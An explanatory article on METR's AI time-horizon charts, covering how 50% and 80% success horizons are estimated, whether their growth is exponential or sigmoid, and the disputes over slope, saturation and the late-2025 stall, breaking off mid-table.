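# Sigmoid or exponential: reading AI capability curves at the 50% and 80% success thresholds

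## What the capability charts measure and what is in dispute

Capability charts plot a measure of what AI systems can do against the systems' release dates. The best-known chart comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit that published it in March 2025 and kept adding points until May 2026. Its vertical axis shows each system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, at which a statistical fit predicts the system will succeed at a stated rate. The horizons rise from a couple of seconds for a 2019 system to many hours for the 2026 systems. Some readers see exponential growth with no foreseeable end, while others see an S-shaped curve that will soon level off. The reading also depends on the success rate, because a system's horizon is several times shorter at 80% success than at 50%.

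### How METR builds the chart

The measurements use a fixed set of tasks, called the task suite. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 170 tasks, nearly all from three collections. SWAA has 66 single steps of software work that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. HCAST has 97 tasks from software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench adds seven machine-learning research problems of eight hours each. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to achieve a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies. In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks.

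METR times professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, as they do the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of 30 minutes and two hours give one hour, where an ordinary average would give 75 minutes. For the 29% of tasks in the current suite that have no usable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate, according to an outside statistical review, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). The professionals are also new to each problem. When METR gave contractors real issues from one of its code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours, though someone who knows the code might finish it in a few minutes.

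The AI systems then attempt the same tasks. Each works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and read the results. It makes several independent attempts per task (about eight in the original paper, six in METR's current procedure), and a scoring program marks each attempt pass or fail. For tasks with graded scores, METR sets the pass mark at a human level of performance. How long the AI system takes does not affect its score.

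For each system METR next fits a success curve, which gives the predicted success rate as a function of task length:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *t* is the task's human time, and *h* and the slope β are the values that best match the observed passes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. With natural logarithms, a horizon of one hour and a slope of 1, the curve gives 80% success on a 15-minute task and 20% on a four-hour task. A steeper slope would bring those two lengths closer together, so β determines the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons.

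In the tests by Kwa and colleagues, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, passed practically all the SWAA attempts, 54% of those on HCAST and 7% of those on RE-Bench. The curve fitted to these results falls to 50% at a task length of about 39 minutes, so METR plots o1 at its release date and a height of 39 minutes. The same procedure gives two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025.

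The horizon is the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success, so a model can fail some shorter tasks and complete some longer ones. For example, o3 succeeded at several tasks of more than four hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a summary by another research group, opens by describing the result as the longest task that a model can complete, which is too loose.

The vertical axis is logarithmic, so going from two seconds to four takes as much height as going from one hour to two. The points in the original paper lie close to a straight line on this scale, and a regression of the logarithm of the horizon on release date gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the horizons are estimated without using release dates. The straight line is therefore an empirical finding, and they do not dispute it.

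The height of any single point is much less certain than the slope of the line. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The slope is more certain because all systems are tested on the same tasks, so a selection that happens to be too easy or too hard shifts their horizons in the same direction.

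### Exponential growth and sigmoids

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. The doubling time is how long it takes to double. A one-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches two hours after seven months, four after 14 and eight after 21.

Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in a forecast. Going from o1's 39-minute horizon to a working month of 167 hours requires about eight doublings, which Kwa and colleagues estimated would take 4.8 years at 218 days each. Overstating o1's horizon by a factor of two would delay the date by 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years. In January 2026, METR reported a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, but 131 days for systems since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. At 89 days each, eight doublings would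 take just under two years.

A sigmoid, or logistic curve, begins like an exponential, bends, and levels off. Its formula is

$$h(d) = \frac{C}{1+e^{-k(d-d_0)}}$$

where *d* is the date and *C* is the ceiling, the value that the curve approaches and never passes. The date *d*₀ is the inflection point, at which the curve stops steepening. For a logistic curve it falls at half the ceiling. (METR's success curve has the same mathematical shape, but it runs over task length. The dispute is about a sigmoid over calendar time.) The table sets an exponential with a seven-month doubling time beside two sigmoids that start from the same one-hour horizon and have the same steepness.

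| Months | Exponential | Sigmoid, ceiling 17 hours | Sigmoid, ceiling 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 h | 1.0 h | 1.0 h |
| 7 | 2 h | 1.9 h | 2.0 h |
| 14 | 4 h | 3.4 h | 3.9 h |
| 21 | 8 h | 5.7 h | 7.7 h |
| 28 | 16 h | 8.5 h | 14.6 h |
| 35 | 32 h | 11.3 h | 26.8 h |
| 42 | 64 h | 13.6 h | 45.9 h |

With a ceiling of 17 hours, the curve reaches its inflection point at month 28, when the horizon is 8.5 hours. The horizon grows by 2.8 hours in the seven months before that point, 2.8 hours in the seven months after it, and 2.3 hours in the next seven. Percentage growth starts to slow much earlier, so on a logarithmic axis the curve falls below the exponential's straight line well before the inflection point.

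The last column shows that after 28 months, the sigmoid with the higher ceiling is less than 10% below the exponential, while METR's error bars have usually extended about a factor of two in each direction. No fit to such points could distinguish the two curves, though they diverge soon afterwards.

### What 50% success means, and why METR reports it

A system with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds in about half its attempts at two-hour tasks, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which carries the current chart, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes (3 hours 34 minutes on the enlarged suite). Among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

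So a good part of the uncertainty is about which task the system is given, and less of it comes from random variation between attempts than the phrase "50% chance" suggests. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. If every attempt were an independent draw from the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all passes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. Retrying therefore helps with some failed tasks, but a large share of them will fail again.

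A two-hour horizon does not mean that a person can safely hand over every task shorter than two hours. METR observes in its note on limits that some work needs success rates of 98% or more before automation is worthwhile, because errors have serious consequences or are hard to detect. The horizon also depends on the kind of task in the suite. When METR applied the method to visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than on software tasks.

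METR chose 50% partly because of how its method works. The method adapts item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, which defines a test-taker's ability as the difficulty at which a right answer is as likely as a wrong one. In METR's version, that point is *h*, one of the two numbers the fit produces. The choice was also practical. Kwa and colleagues explain that estimating a horizon at a given success rate requires many tasks of about the right length on which the system succeeds at about that rate. Near 50%, a modest suite supplies plenty of passes and failures. The original paper included the 80% horizon to check whether the choice of threshold changed the trend, and at that time it hardly did.

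The current task suite is too small to measure a 99% horizon. METR estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, and the entire suite has 228. Even with 300 tasks in a band, a system at its 99% horizon would fail only about three, so the result would depend on those three being fair. If 2% of the tasks were broken or wrongly scored, no system could get above 98%, and the procedure would assign every system a 99% horizon of zero. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and harder to time reliably. METR expects the trend at very high success rates to resemble the trends at 50% and 80%, but it is extrapolating from those lower thresholds, and nobody has measured the trend at 99%.

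### The dispute

METR holds that growth has been exponential and that the horizon data show no sign of slowing. It considers a logistic trend a poor choice because, when one is fitted to the early part of such a curve, small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading systems up to November 2025 and puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025. It presents this as a plausible alternative and grants that data alone cannot rule out either shape. Others doubt that the measurements can support such arguments. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post about the original suite, notes that the progress of 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, a range in which the suite had just 14 tasks. The positions overlap, since Kwa and colleagues themselves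 wrote that, without evidence of levelling off, it is essentially impossible to predict when or whether a plateau will come. The disagreement is over whether such evidence now exists, and how much weight a straight line deserves without it.

A chart of this kind can flatten because the systems are improving more slowly than before (a slowdown) or because the test can no longer measure further improvement, whether or not there is any (saturation). Suppose the longest tasks in a test take one hour, and success follows the curve above with a slope of 1. A system with a 20-hour horizon passes about 95% of the one-hour tasks, and a system with a 40-hour horizon passes about 98%. Doubling the horizon raises the score on these tasks by less than three points, a difference that a few faulty tasks could hide.

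METR's chart is vulnerable to the same problem. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated", and the chart now carries a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimate may keep rising as the suite saturates, because a fitted curve can cross 50% at a length beyond that of most tasks, but it then depends increasingly on a few long tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. In a March note on modelling choices, METR (2026) reported that correcting one error in the fitting procedure had lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

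A forecaster who mistakes saturation of the test for a slowdown in progress will treat the test's ceiling as a limit on the technology. If the true horizon keeps doubling every seven months, a forecast stuck at that ceiling will be too low by a factor of two after seven months and by a factor of eight after 21. Mistaking a real slowdown for saturation produces the opposite error, which compounds in the same way. Adding longer tasks can distinguish the two cases, because measured growth will recover if the test caused the bend but not if progress slowed.

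## First step: identify which quantity follows the sigmoid

People who argue about capability charts apply the word "sigmoid" to three different curves.

| Curve | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | What levelling off means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success curve | Task length | One system's success rate | The tasks are very easy or very hard for that system |
| Score over time | Release date | Success rate on a fixed set of tasks | The score is nearing 100%, or some lower cap |
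| Horizon over time | Release date | Task length at 50% success | The horizon has stopped growing |

Only the horizon over time can show that its growth is ending. The success curve and the score must eventually flatten, even while the horizon grows exponentially, because no success rate can exceed 100%. Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to the horizons themselves, in minutes, so it bears on whether growth is ending.

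### Success against task length

METR's success curve describes one system at one moment, so its flat ends don't show how fast AI is progressing. Even its S shape depends partly on the axis, because METR plots task length logarithmically. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, fitted the same data about equally well with exponential decay, in which every extra minute of task length cuts the chance of success by the same factor. That curve looks like a sigmoid only on a logarithmic axis.

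Ord took the fit to mean that a system runs a constant risk of failure per minute of human time. He later proposed instead that the risk declines as the task goes on. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), the curve supports neither reading, because it compares different tasks and so cannot separate changes in risk during a task from differences in difficulty between tasks.

### How an exponential horizon produces an S-shaped score

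Suppose the horizon grows exponentially from a starting value *h*₀ at a rate *g*. From here on, *t* is the date and *T* is the human time of a task:

$$h(t) = h_0\,e^{gt}$$

Putting this into the success curve gives the success rate on tasks of one fixed length:

$$p(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h_0 + gt - \ln T)\big) = \sigma\big(\beta g\,(t - t_T)\big), \qquad t_T = \frac{\ln(T/h_0)}{g}$$

This is the formula of a logistic curve over time, with a ceiling of 100%. Its inflection point is *t*<sub>T</sub>, the date on which the horizon reaches *T*. If the horizon grows exactly exponentially and the slope β stays constant, success on tasks of fixed length is exactly logistic. The same data therefore form an S-curve on a chart of scores and a straight line on a logarithmic chart of horizons.

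A slope of 0.85 and a doubling time of four months are realistic values for a worked example. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 for the original suite. If that slope is measured per doubling of task length, as in Nguyen and Fithian's version of METR's formula, it equals 0.87 in natural logarithms. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months assuming exponential growth, though a version with a ceiling fitted equally well.

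With a four-month doubling time, *g* is ln 2 / 4, or 0.173 per month, and β*g* is 0.147. Going from 20% to 80% success raises the logarithm of the odds from −1.39 to 1.39, which takes 2.77 / 0.147, or about 19 months. Going from 80% to 95% takes about 11 more months, and going from 95% to 99% takes another 11. The score gains 60 points, then 15, then four, while the horizon keeps doubling every four months.

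The table starts from a one-hour horizon and uses the same slope and doubling time.

| Months | Horizon | Success on one-hour tasks | Success on eight-hour tasks | Gain on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 h | 50% | 15% | |
| 4 | 2 h | 64% | 24% | 9 points |
| 8 | 4 h | 76% | 36% | 12 points |
| 12 | 8 h | 85% | 50% | 14 points |
| 16 | 16 h | 91% | 64% | 14 points |
| 20 | 32 h | 95% | 76% | 12 points |
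| 24 | 64 h | 97% | 85% | 9 points |
| 28 | 128 h | 98% | 91% | 6 points |
| 32 | 256 h | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

The gains shrink as the score approaches 100% because each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, here 1.8, while fewer failures are left to remove. The score rises at a rate of β*gp*(1 − *p*), which is 3.7 percentage points a month at 50% success, 2.4 at 80% and 0.7 at 95%.

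The inflection point of a score therefore depends on the length of the tasks. In the table, it falls at month 0 for one-hour tasks and at month 12 for eight-hour tasks, for the same systems. When a benchmark score passes its steepest point, the horizon has passed the typical length of the benchmark's tasks, which can happen whether or not the horizon's growth is slowing.

Looking for a slowdown in a score requires converting it into odds first. A score on tasks of fixed length that goes from 50% to 80% in one year and from 80% to 94% in the next has not slowed, because the odds of success roughly quadrupled each year. If the score had reached only 90% in the second year, the odds would have risen by a factor of 2.25, and the logarithm of the horizon would have grown a little under 60% as fast as in the first year.

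If the horizon itself reached a ceiling, success rates would level off below 100%. With a ceiling of 17 hours and a slope of 0.85, for example, success would settle at about 92% on one-hour tasks, 65% on eight-hour tasks and 33% on 40-hour tasks. Under exponential growth, all three would keep rising toward 100%. Faulty tasks can also hold a score below 100%, so a single flat score does not prove that the horizon has stopped growing.

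### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The derivation assumes that all systems have the same slope, while METR's standard method fits a separate slope to each. When Nguyen and Fithian tested both versions on tasks they had left out of the fit, the shared slope did better on 11 of their 12 measures.

The success curve need not be logistic either. Under Ord's exponential decay, success on a task of length *T* is 2 to the power −*T*/*h*, where *h* is the horizon. Success is 6% when the horizon is a quarter of the task's length and 50% when the two are equal. Horizons of two, four, eight and 16 times the task's length give 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. This S-curve is lopsided, but its gains also shrink near the top while the horizon doubles steadily.

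Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to plot estimated success over time at seven task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Their vertical axis is the logarithm of the odds of success, so a logistic curve appears as a straight line. If all systems share a slope, and difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, each of the seven lines is a shifted and rescaled version of METR's own chart.

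Estimating from the data how difficulty rises with human time moved the lines for four-minute and 15-minute tasks close together, because tasks between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both steps have the same height on METR's chart. A straight line on that chart is good evidence that the horizon is growing exponentially, but every doubling may not have taken the same amount of improvement.

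The slope can also differ greatly between kinds of work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, drew more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations and ran them on 41 language models. Experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. Success fell only slightly with task length. A task ten times as long had log-odds of success 0.27 lower, which is a slope of about 0.12 per natural-log unit of task length, roughly a seventh of the slope in the worked example.

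Mertens and colleagues estimated that the task length at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which is faster than METR's trend, but success rates rose by only eight to ten percentage points a year. The formula accounts for both numbers, because with a slope of 0.12 the odds of success take almost two years to double, and going from 20% to 80% on a fixed task would take nearly eight years. The same results therefore look like slow, steady progress when plotted as success rates and like rapid exponential growth when plotted as horizons. Newer systems were better by about the same amount on short and long tasks, as they must be if all systems share the same slope.

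### The objection from raw scores

If scores and horizons are two views of the same results, a sceptic can ask why anyone should prefer the one that shows an exponential. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* raised this objection, pointing out that o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had scored about 66%, 70% and 75% on METR's suite. The horizon roughly tripled over the same sequence. The commenter added that a chart of scores would suit people who think AI has stalled, since it would show a gain of about ten points after a year of rapidly growing investment.

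The post had gone further and called the exponential trend almost a tautology. Its author took each system's overall accuracy on HCAST, assumed a slope of 0.7 for every system, and calculated which horizon would produce that accuracy given the task lengths. This reproduced the trend without using any information about which tasks each system had passed. METR uses a similar conversion for benchmarks that publish only an overall score, but warns that the errors can be large when the horizon is far from the benchmark's median task length.

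Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, explains why this works. When every system attempts every task, the number of passes contains nearly all the information the fit can use to estimate the horizon, or all of it if the slope is shared. Lewis plotted score against horizon and found that about six points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. By this rule, nine points correspond to one and a half doublings, or a factor of 2.8, which fits the three systems above.

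The six points follow from the design of the suite. Its tasks run from one second to 30 hours, a span of almost 17 doublings. If task lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the horizon would bring another 6% of the tasks within reach. The overall score would then rise in a nearly straight line as the horizon grew exponentially, and would flatten only when the horizon approached the longest tasks. With a slope of 0.85, the score would rise about six points when the horizon doubled from one minute to two, 3.4 points from 15 hours to 30, and 1.8 points from 60 hours to 120.

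A METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity in a forum reply, accepted most of this description but rejected the charge of tautology. The staff member attributed the trend to three things: the tasks are roughly log-distributed in length, raw scores have risen roughly linearly over time, and systems consistently find longer tasks harder. The logistic curve is not one of them, and when the staff member replaced it with a straight line against the logarithm of task length, the horizons still grew exponentially, though some error bars became enormous.

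Another participant fitted no overall curve. For each task length, this person estimated the success rate from tasks of similar length and kept every length at which 50% remained plausible. The intervals were wider than METR's, but the trend was similar. The post's author said these results had moved them towards thinking that the logistic fit did not matter. In METR's own tests, however, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 35%, which is about two and a half months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

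The post also questioned the claim that longer tasks are consistently harder. Kwa and colleagues had found that average success falls by about seven points with each doubling of task length, and that length accounts for 83% of the variation between tasks. The post's author suspected that the one-step SWAA tasks produced this pattern. When a commenter removed them, the drop per doubling hardly changed, but length accounted for only about half of the variation. One of METR's authors replied, correctly, that a narrower range of lengths automatically lowers that share, but length still leaves about half of the variation among the longer tasks unexplained.

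### Whether the logarithm is a fair choice

The remaining disagreement is about measuring ability on a logarithmic scale of human time. Lewis grants that METR measured the task times independently, and that the tight relation between score and horizon is an empirical finding. He explains this relation by saying that the time a person needs rises exponentially as tasks get harder. A mathematics student may take a hundred times as long as a doctoral student to solve an exam problem, but few people would conclude that the doctoral student is a hundred times better at mathematics. On this view, steady gains in ability appear as exponential growth because they are measured in human time.

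METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes on the enlarged suite and its successor, Opus 4.6, a horizon of 719 minutes. He also shows that if the horizon were literally an amount of capability, the step between those two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The same is true of any quantity that more than doubles from one version to the next, and it is hard to believe that capability in general grows this way.

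One of METR's authors defended the exponential relation in the same thread using the example of buying groceries, which consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each step up in complexity combines several tasks from the level below, human time multiplies with every level. Evidence from AI systems also supports using the logarithm. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks on several benchmarks from AI results and found that it rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The resulting horizons doubled about every six months. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between two and 30 minutes is an exception to this linear pattern within METR's suite.

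The critics have established that a horizon contains little information beyond the score and the task lengths, and that a tripled horizon does not mean a system is three times as capable. But they have not shown that the trend was bound to appear. Another commenter pointed out that whether an additional solved task continues the trend depends on when a system solves it. If scores had stayed at 66% for a year after o3, the horizon would have stayed flat too, whatever curve METR had fitted. The trend therefore depends on the steady rise in AI systems' scores, which the transformation cannot create.

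METR's side of this exchange matters more for the dispute over a plateau, because a conversion that turns steady gains into exponential growth would also turn an end to those gains into a flat horizon. The critics' argument is stronger against people who read the height of the curve as an amount of intelligence or economic value, because neither scores nor horizons are known to be proportional to those quantities.

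## Computing the 50% and 80% horizons and comparing their trends

METR calculates both horizons from one fitted curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. Because the curve's slope, β, fixes the ratio between the two horizons, the 80% trend can be weaker than the 50% trend only if β has been changing.

### From one horizon to the other

At 80% success, the odds of success are four to one. Putting this into the success curve gives β(ln *h*₅₀ − ln *h*₈₀) = ln 4, which METR's March note rearranges as

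$$h_{80} = h_{50}\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The formula also works backwards. Anyone who has both published horizons can recover the slope, because β = ln 4 / ln(*h*₅₀/*h*₈₀).

| Slope β | *h*₅₀ divided by *h*₈₀ | Doublings between them | Delay at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8 months |
| 0.85 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 9 months |
| 0.60 | 10.1 | 3.3 | 13 months |
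| 0.40 | 32 | 5.0 | 20 months |

The last column is the time until the 80% horizon reaches the current 50% horizon, if the slope stays the same. Ord made this calculation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, using the first version of METR's paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of about four, and horizons were doubling every seven months. He concluded that tasks AI agents could complete with 50% success would be completed with 80% success about 14 months later.

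Because a single curve is fitted to all the results, gains on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. The 20% horizon is *h*₅₀ multiplied by 4 to the power 1/β, so the 50% horizon is always the geometric mean of the 20% and 80% horizons. Suppose a system has horizons of 15 minutes, one hour and four hours at 80%, 50% and 20% success. Its successor passes more of the long tasks, and the new fit gives a 50% horizon of 80 minutes and a 20% horizon of 16 hours. The 80% horizon must then be 80² / 960, or 6.7 minutes, even if the successor did no worse on any short task.

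In its January note on limits, METR acknowledges this effect and recommends a more flexible curve to anyone who wants to measure high success rates with a large enough benchmark. METR's own suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

### When the two trends differ

Taking logarithms of the formula and differentiating with respect to the date *t* gives the growth rate of the 80% horizon, where *g* is the growth rate of the 50% horizon:

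$$\frac{d\ln h_{80}}{dt} = g + \frac{\ln 4}{\beta^2}\,\frac{d\beta}{dt}$$

If β is constant, the second term is zero, and the two trends are parallel lines on a logarithmic chart. The 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon if β is falling, which means success curves are getting flatter, and faster if β is rising. A low β by itself makes the gap between the two horizons wide but does not slow the 80% trend.

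Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every four months while β falls from 0.85 to 0.60 over a year. The 50% horizon grows eightfold, but the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon rises from 5.1 to 10.1, so the 80% horizon grows only about fourfold, doubling every 5.9 months. If β then stays at 0.60, the 80% horizon goes back to doubling every four months. If β instead returns to 0.85 over the following year, the 80% horizon doubles every three months during that year and ends where it would have been had β never fallen.

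The same fall in β within four months would stop the 80% horizon from growing, because the ratio would double along with the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon followed a sigmoid and β stayed constant, both horizons would flatten at the same time and by the same percentage. An 80% horizon that stands still while the 50% horizon doubles is therefore evidence of a change in the shape of the success curve rather than an approaching ceiling. Only the 50% horizon's growth rate can show whether *g* is shrinking.

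### The two horizons in METR's data

In the first version of METR's 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues reported doubling times of 212 days for the 50% horizon and 213 days for the 80% horizon. The current version gives 207 and 204 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but grew at nearly the same rate. When METR assessed OpenAI's coding system GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it expected 80% horizons to remain about four times shorter than 50% horizons over the next six months, unless robustness improved significantly.

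The table continues the series. Values from the original suite and from the enlarged one (version 1.1) are not directly comparable, and neither are values from before and after METR's correction of 3 March 2026.

| System | Date | Suite version | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Original | 5.4 min | 0.97 min | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Original | 59 min | 15 min | 1.01 |
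| o3 | April 2025 | Original | 94 min | 21.4 min | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Original | 137 min | 26 min | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | Original | 162 min | 32 min | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Original | 289 min | 27 min | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1.1, before correction | 320 min | 42 min (see below) | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1.1, corrected | 719 min | about 70 min | 0.60 |
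| Best 80% value on the chart | April 2026 | 1.1, corrected | – | 90 min | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 1.1, corrected | at least 16 h | 186 min (reported) | at most 0.84 |

The 80% values for GPT-4 and o3 are the 50% horizons from METR's January release divided by ratios that a commenter listed under the 2026 forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*. The January release also lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 173 minutes instead of 162, which would make its slope 0.82. For Opus 4.6, METR's March note gives an 80% horizon of 76 minutes, including a 9% increase from an adjustment for noisy task times. Removing that increase gives 70 minutes.

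The April figure of 90 minutes must belong to a different system from Opus 4.6, which had the highest 50% horizon at the time. Dividing the 50% record by the 80% record would give a ratio of eight, but possibly no single system had that ratio.

The March correction affects the comparison of trends as well as individual values. The old procedure included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. According to METR, this generally lowered the 80% horizons. It also raised the 50% horizons of strong systems and lowered those of weak ones. The effect on 80% horizons was larger for earlier systems, so the correction raises the early part of that series more and makes its growth look slightly slower.

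### The stall of late 2025

On the original suite, the leading system's 50% horizon rose from 137 minutes in August 2025 to 289 minutes in late November. The 80% horizon was 26 minutes for GPT-5, 32 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 27 for Opus 4.5. Anyone looking only at the 80% chart could reasonably have concluded that progress had stopped.

The individual values are too uncertain to support strong conclusions. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 80% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 9 to 80 minutes. Even allowing for errors common to all systems, a difference of five minutes is well within the margin of error.

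The timing is also a reason not to read the stall as a trend. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November and Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November. The implied slope fell from 0.85 for the first to 0.58 for the second. AI systems in general cannot have changed that much in five days, so most of the drop must reflect a difference between these two systems or measurement error.

The earlier slopes show no clear direction either. In the commenter's list, the 50% horizon is 5.5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-4, 6.8 times for o1, 4.4 times for o3, 5.2 times for GPT-5 and 5.4 times for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5 has the highest ratio, 10.6, followed by DeepSeek's R1-0528 at 8.5 and xAI's Grok 4 at 7.1.

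*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* disagrees, reporting that the curves of OpenAI's systems became significantly flatter over time (one-sided *p* ≈ 0.04). Across all companies, the trend was significant only when Opus 4.5 was included. OpenAI's result may be due in large part to its earliest system, GPT-3.5, which has a ratio of only 3.5. From GPT-4 onwards, the ratios go up and down.

A long stall would also have implausible consequences under METR's model. Suppose the 80% horizon stayed at 27 minutes for a year while the 50% horizon of 289 minutes doubled every four months. The 50% horizon would reach 39 hours and β would fall to 0.31. By symmetry, the 20% horizon would be about 3,300 hours, so a system that failed one in five half-hour tasks would complete one in five projects lasting 20 working months. The suite cannot test this because it has no tasks longer than 30 hours,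 but it is hard to believe, so such a stall is more likely to be temporary or a result of the fit.

### The 42-minute figure

A METR author gave a higher value for Opus 4.5 in the comments on Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The author compared METR's 80% horizons with Moss's and gave METR's value for the last system in the analysis as 42 minutes, adding "I think Claude 4.5 Opus". That identification is likely correct, because Moss added GPT-5.2 only in a later update. The value comes from the enlarged suite and is consistent with the 320 minutes that METR reported there at 50%. The analysis predates the March correction, which would probably raise the 80% value a little.

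The figure makes the stall less dramatic, because it lowers the ratio for Opus 4.5 from 10.7 to 7.6. But it is not evidence that the 80% horizon had started growing again, because it is a new measurement of the same system, and the enlarged suite also raised the horizons of other systems, including GPT-5. If GPT-5 kept its slope of 0.83, its new 50% horizon of 214 minutes would put its 80% horizon at about 41 minutes, almost the same as Opus 4.5's. A chart that joined GPT-5's old 26 minutes to Opus 4.5's new 42 would show growth that came entirely from the change of suite.

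The shape of the curve matters even more. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) refitted METR's data for 18 systems released between March 2023 and December 2025. One fit used isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer. Each horizon then depends mainly on results for tasks near that length, so very long tasks have little influence on the 80% horizon.

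On this fit, the 80% horizon was 51 minutes for o3, 66 for GPT-5, 53 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 90 for Opus 4.5 and 102 for GPT-5.2. The stall between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 no longer appears. But these values are noisy. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons ranges from 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro to 19 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and differences in the systems' actual reliability are unlikely to explain so wide a range.

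### The recovery in 2026

The 80% horizon then rose more than fourfold in under six months, from 42 minutes for Opus 4.5 to a reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on 8 May. In between, Opus 4.6 reached about 70 minutes in February, and the best value on the chart in April was 90 minutes. The correction accounts for some of the increase, but METR's description of its effect on recent systems gives no reason to think it accounts for most.

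Ord's prediction put the best 80% horizon at 59 minutes in April 2026, fourteen months after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The actual figure was 90 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had passed 59 minutes two months earlier. The change of suite does not explain the difference, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes on the enlarged suite. Even with the stall included, the 80% horizon doubled in less than the seven months that Ord had used.

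It is less clear whether success curves also became steeper again. Opus 4.6 has an implied slope of 0.60, close to that of Opus 4.5 on the original suite, so the 80% horizon started growing again before the curves had regained their earlier steepness. For Mythos Preview, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply a slope of 0.84, about the same as GPT-5's, while 31 hours would imply 0.60. Measurements in that range are too unreliable to tell which slope is closer to the true one.

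### How the start and end dates change the answer

The choice of dates can reverse which horizon appears to double faster. The next table shows doubling times calculated from the two systems at the ends of each period, using only values from the original suite. A regression over many systems would be more stable, but two-point calculations show how much a single system can matter.

| Period | Days | Doubling time at 50% | Doubling time at 80% |
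|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 877 | 188 days | 185 days |
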